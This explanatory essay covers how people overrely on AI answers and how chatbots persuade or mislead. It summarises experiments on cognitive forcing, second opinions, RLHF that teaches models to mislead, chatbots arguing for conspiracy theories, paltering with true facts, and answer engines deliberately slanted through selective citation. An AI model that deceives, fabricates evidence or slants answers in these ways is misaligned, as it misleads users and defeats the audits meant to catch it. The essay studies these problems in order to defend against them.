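Warnings and confidence displays still let people accept an answer without thinking about it. Cognitive forcing makes this harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it:

- **On demand:** people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people made their own decision first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
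- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was right about which ingredient to replace 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score, and others had no AI.

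| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the whole decision, which also included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

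Overall accuracy hardly changed, although people did much better when the AI was wrong. They must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right. Working backwards from the averages, they picked the right ingredient in about 72% of those cases with an immediate explanation and 67% with cognitive forcing. Discernment would then have risen from about 8 points to 19, so cognitive forcing did more than make people sceptical. But with the same effects, it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. (These are rough figures, because small rounding differences in the averages would change them.)

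Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing helped both high and low scorers spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the harder task of getting the whole decision right, it significantly helped only high scorers, whose success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the rate for low scorers rose from 3% to 6%. Low scorers therefore benefited less, though they may be the people who most need help resisting wrong answers.

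People rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex. On average, they did not like or trust these systems significantly less, but those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The implied answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment work similarly, because people have to think to extract the advice. With a language model, they similarly helped people reject wrong advice but took more time. However, everyone in that experiment had already answered each question alone, as in the "update" form here. Implied answers might make more difference in an ordinary chatbot, where people can ask for an answer without attempting one first.

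### Explanations framed as questions

An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. Suppose a user reads that solar panels must be harmful because a neighbour became ill after installing them. The AI would ordinarily explain that one case doesn't prove the cause. It could instead ask, "If one person becomes ill after installing solar panels, does it follow that the panels caused the illness?" The user then has to supply the last step of the reasoning rather than simply adopt the AI's verdict.

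In a 2023 experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues found that questions from an AI helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than ordinary explanations did. But the AI was always correct, so the result does not show whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. A question can also mislead people by drawing attention to a weakness that isn't there. Questions help mainly with faulty reasoning, not with invented facts.

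### Second opinions

Another way to make people think more carefully is to show them what someone else decided. Lu and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, aided by an AI's recommendation.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another person's judgement next to the AI's. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also rejected more of its right ones, especially if the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not significantly change. They took longer to decide but were more confident in their correct decisions. A second experiment, with 516 people, found similar results whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

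A calculation shows why disagreement can make people reject right answers. Suppose the AI and the second adviser each judge 80 out of 100 reviews correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Second adviser agrees | Second adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 64 | 16 |
| AI wrong (20) | 4 | 16 |

When the AI and the second adviser agree, the AI is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only half the time, so the user knows that the review is difficult but not which adviser to believe. A user who always sided with the second adviser would avoid 16 of the AI's errors but lose 16 of its right answers. Disagreement is most useful to users who respond by rereading the review.

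In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Across all participants, the option again reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, but it no longer slowed decisions. In one condition, where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, people who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong recommendations than similar people without the option, and they didn't reject more right ones. This is a promising result for letting users decide when they need help, although the people who asked may have differed from those who didn't.

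For users of an answer engine, the easiest second opinion is often another chatbot's. The calculation above assumes that the two advisers make unrelated mistakes, but two language models may have learned the same mistake from similar text. If the second model repeated all 20 of the first one's errors, the two would agree on every wrong answer, and asking the second would only make the user more confident in those answers.

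## Can a tool that shows its evidence still manipulate?

Yes, a tool can cite only accurate sources and still lead people to a false conclusion by leaving out the sources that point the other way. Most of the features described so far help users find mistakes in what a tool has told them, but when a tool leaves out a source, users have nothing on the page to check.

So far, wrong answers have mostly been honest errors. But a company might set up its answer engine to favour its own products, or someone might use a chatbot to spread a rumour. Training might also reward a model for answers that people find convincing, even if no one intends to mislead them.

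### A one-sided answer with accurate citations

Suppose a parent asks a research assistant whether a four-day school week improves test results, and there are ten equally good studies on the question. Three found better results, five found no clear difference and two found worse results. The assistant says that a four-day week improves results and describes the three favourable studies, with a link to each.

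| What the parent might check | What they would find |
|---|---|
| Do the links work? | Yes |
| Does each study support the sentence that cites it? | Yes |
| Are the three studies reliable? | Yes, as reliable as the other seven |
| Does the research as a whole support the answer? | No, but the three studies don't show this |

Citation precision and recall are both 100% for the sentences that describe the studies. In the earlier formula s·o·n, s is zero unless one of the three studies discusses the others.

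How much the three studies should count depends on how the assistant chose them. If only three of the ten studies are favourable, the chance of picking all three at random is 1 in 120 (3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8). A parent who assumes the studies were chosen fairly therefore has good reason to think that most of the research is favourable. But if the assistant reports only favourable studies, the parent has learned only that at least three exist.

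A campaign leaflet might describe the same three studies, but its readers know it is one-sided and can allow for that. People expect a research assistant to summarise the evidence fairly. Designing the assistant to pick favourable studies exploits that expectation, which is manipulation under the working definition used here. If the assistant gave the same answer because its search engine happened to rank those three studies first, that would be an honest error, but the parent would see the same page.

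### More claims, more persuasion

Presenting facts and evidence seems to be one of the most effective ways for a chatbot to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

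Researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction did. Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing the issue in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

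Instructions that led models to make more factual claims also tended to make the models more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But when the most persuasive models focused on facts and evidence, a smaller share of their claims was accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
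| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With 25 claims, about 15 or 16 would be accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate. With 10 claims, about 8 would be accurate and 2 inaccurate. The instruction therefore exposed people to more true claims as well as more false ones.

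Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI had also trained two versions of GPT-4o differently. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

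Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the experiments.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive either. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims. (The researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself, so something else about the instruction to use evidence may also have mattered.)

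This is partly reassuring, because changing your mind after hearing relevant facts is often sensible. But people can't check so many claims in the time they have. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Checking 25 claims would take about an hour at the pace in Si and colleagues' experiment, where people with Wikipedia passages took two and a half minutes per claim.

The results apply less directly to a single reply from an answer engine, because conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. The experiments didn't vary whether claims came with citations, so they don't show whether links would have made the models more persuasive.

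Accuracy can fall much further when training rewards persuasion alone. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small models only for changing the belief of a "receiver". In one set of tests with a stubborn receiver, the models made about one fabricated claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. These results don't show how well people would resist the models.

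### Can accurate claims support a false conclusion?

Evidence from an AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello and others reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues replicated that effect and tested whether a chatbot could increase belief just as easily.

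In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated about 90% of the theories as false.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

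| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. Telling it to be accurate reduced its ability to spread them by almost two-thirds, but hardly affected its ability to correct them. This supports the view that limiting a tool to accurate claims makes it less persuasive when it argues for falsehoods.

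The accuracy instruction worked partly because GPT-4o did not always argue for the theory. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. People's belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o made the case with mostly accurate claims and still raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its original effect, even though the theory was usually false.

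Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. A chatbot can emphasise suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side to suggest a false connection. For example, it might say that a company's director sold shares in March and that the company announced a loss in April. Both statements could be true, but the director might have scheduled the sale a year earlier.

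Participants didn't seem to notice the slant. In the first study, they rated the chatbot about equally unbiased whether it argued for the theory or against it. They also rated the arguments in favour more highly and said these contained more information that was new to them. People had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a chatbot that argued against the theory may have seemed less pleasant to talk to.

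The fourth study used four of the strongest models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The researchers told the models to argue for the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

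GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can build models that resist such requests. Among the other three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims but changed people's beliefs at least as much as the other two did. With only three models, this isn't strong evidence, but it fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that falsehoods are not the main source of persuasion.

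Truth did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. In the fourth study, participants also wrote imaginary social media posts. Arguments against the theories made people much less willing to share posts supporting those theories, while arguments in favour had little effect.

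In these studies, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take, and the participants had not made up their minds. The results show that someone can use a chatbot to mislead people with accurate claims, but they don't show how often ordinary answers are slanted in this way.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

A model might also learn to select evidence misleadingly without anyone telling it to, because training on human preferences can reward answers that merely sound convincing. This training is often done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a "reward model" learns to predict which answers people prefer and the main model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

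In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF had made models' wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could test.

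| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The trained models sometimes invented evidence, but they also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. People found this hard to catch even with the passage in front of them, perhaps because it was too long to read properly in three minutes.

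Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the passage task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could score answers only by how convincing the arguments sounded. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage, which was not enough to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue more convincingly.

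The result reversed when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and made other improvements, including using a newer model. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They report that the original team considered the reward models' limited information part of the design, since human judges often lack information too.

The new results cast doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. The judges in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, so that experiment still suggests what can happen when the people or software that reward a model can't check the evidence. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

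### Does experience teach people when to trust an adviser?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people who keep using a misleading tool learn to distrust it only if someone tells them the right answers.

In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for a particular answer, and participants could change their answers. The first four discussions gave the adviser a good or bad record. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

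The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the adviser. The fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had learned the correct answer after each of the earlier discussions, and others had not. These are the shares who switched to the wrong answer after talking to GPT-4.5:

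| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Feedback taught people to resist an adviser with a bad record. But it also made them easier to mislead when the adviser had a good record, since two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain about. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that people preferred the bad adviser.)

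The second experiment found the same thing with questions that participants were unsure about. Without feedback, advisers with good and bad records persuaded 90% and 89% of people. (In this experiment, the adviser's last answer was right about half the time.)

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four discussions in the third experiment, they adopted 81% of the right answers they had initially disagreed with, but only 48% of the wrong ones. Yet they did not become more sceptical of the adviser that gave the wrong answers. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer without being sure the adviser was wrong.

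Feedback also didn't help people work out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. A user who mistakes deliberate bias for occasional error may keep relying on the tool for subjects where nobody has noticed it being wrong.

Most people who use an answer engine don't find out the truth soon afterwards. Someone who follows bad advice about diet or savings may wait years for the result, which will also depend on many other things. For questions about history or politics, there may never be a clear result. One-sided answers are especially unlikely to get corrected. If the parent's school adopts a four-day week and test results fall, the parent might blame the new timetable, a difficult exam or a change of teachers, and would have no particular reason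 to reconsider the three studies.

A tool could also mislead people by earning their trust with correct answers to checkable questions, while slanting only its answers to the few questions that matter to its owner. But it may not need to build up much trust. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and told participants the correct answers, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question switched to its answer. When the adviser was right in all four early discussions, that share rose to 90% on the fifth question, but the increase was not statistically significant.

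These results come from short sessions in which participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the first three experiments involved only students. People might be more careful with a decision that affected them. Participants who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better.

Jones and colleagues also looked for advisers who misled people with true statements, and found misleading statements without any false ones in only 1.4% of 3,563 conversations. The AI advisers were allowed to lie, so they had little reason to limit themselves to true statements. The figure is uncertain, because the researchers often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Monitoring software may also have trouble identifying true but misleading statements, since there is no false claim to flag.

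### Would it help to say that an AI wrote the text?

Some policy proposals would require labels on AI-written text, partly to encourage people to think more critically about it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with messages about public policies, which were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a person, or not labeled. The messages changed people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

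*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes more mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people considered the source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results may partly reflect the difference between trust and reliance, since people can rate an AI-written argument lower and still let it change their minds.

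Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment supports the same conclusion, although it did not use labels. Of the participants who talked to an AI, 94% correctly judged afterwards that it was one. The AI still persuaded people of its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

A label would do even less for users of an answer engine, because they already know they are reading AI-written text. The parent in the example needs to know that there are seven other studies, not who wrote the summary.

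### Showing what an answer leaves out

One remedy for omission is to show the strongest source against the answer. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. In the closest one, by Si and colleagues, participants rejected more wrong verdicts when they saw arguments for both sides, but also rejected more correct ones.

A single contrary source can also give the wrong impression. If the research assistant added one of the two studies that found worse results, the parent would see three studies in favour and one against. That is better than three to none, but it still makes the research look much more favourable than it is. But if 99 studies out of 100 agree, showing the best study on each side makes the question look evenly balanced.

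The tool could therefore also say how it searched and what it found overall:

| Version of the answer | What the parent learns about the ten studies |
|---|---|
| Favourable studies only | Three found better results |
| With the strongest contrary study | Three found better results and one found worse |
| With a count of all the studies | Three found better results, five found no clear difference and two found worse |

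The count is the only version that shows how unusual the favourable studies are. It also gives the parent a claim they can check, because finding an eleventh study would show that the search was incomplete. But a count treats a large, careful study the same as a small, poor one, so the tool would also need to describe the studies' quality when it differs.

Accurate notes about what is missing can help too, as Łajewska and Balog found. But if a company has deliberately slanted its tool, that tool would also choose the opposing source, write the note and count the studies. It could pick a weak study from the other side and make that side look foolish.

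Users can get around this by looking for evidence that the tool did not choose. The parent could search for studies in which a four-day week made no difference or did harm, since opening the assistant's links would never reveal them. But this kind of searching did not clearly make people more accurate in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Asking the same tool for the best evidence against its answer takes less effort. That might work if a poor search or the wording of the question caused the omission, but it is less likely to work if someone built the slant in on purpose.

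Correcting people afterwards can be very effective. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants who had heard arguments for their conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the chatbot had misled them and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, ending up about 6 points lower than before the experiment. But the researchers knew who had been misled and could correct them straight away. When an answer misleads using only true claims, a correction would have to supply the missing context.

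Auditors could also look for omissions before a tool reaches its users. The answer about the four-day week would pass an audit that checks only whether sources support the cited claims. To find the slant, auditors would need their own collection of studies, so they could compare the share of favourable studies in the answer (100%) with the share in the research as a whole (30%). This is practical for subjects where researchers have already gathered and reviewed the evidence. It is much harder for recent events and for political questions, where people may disagree about which sources belong in the collection.
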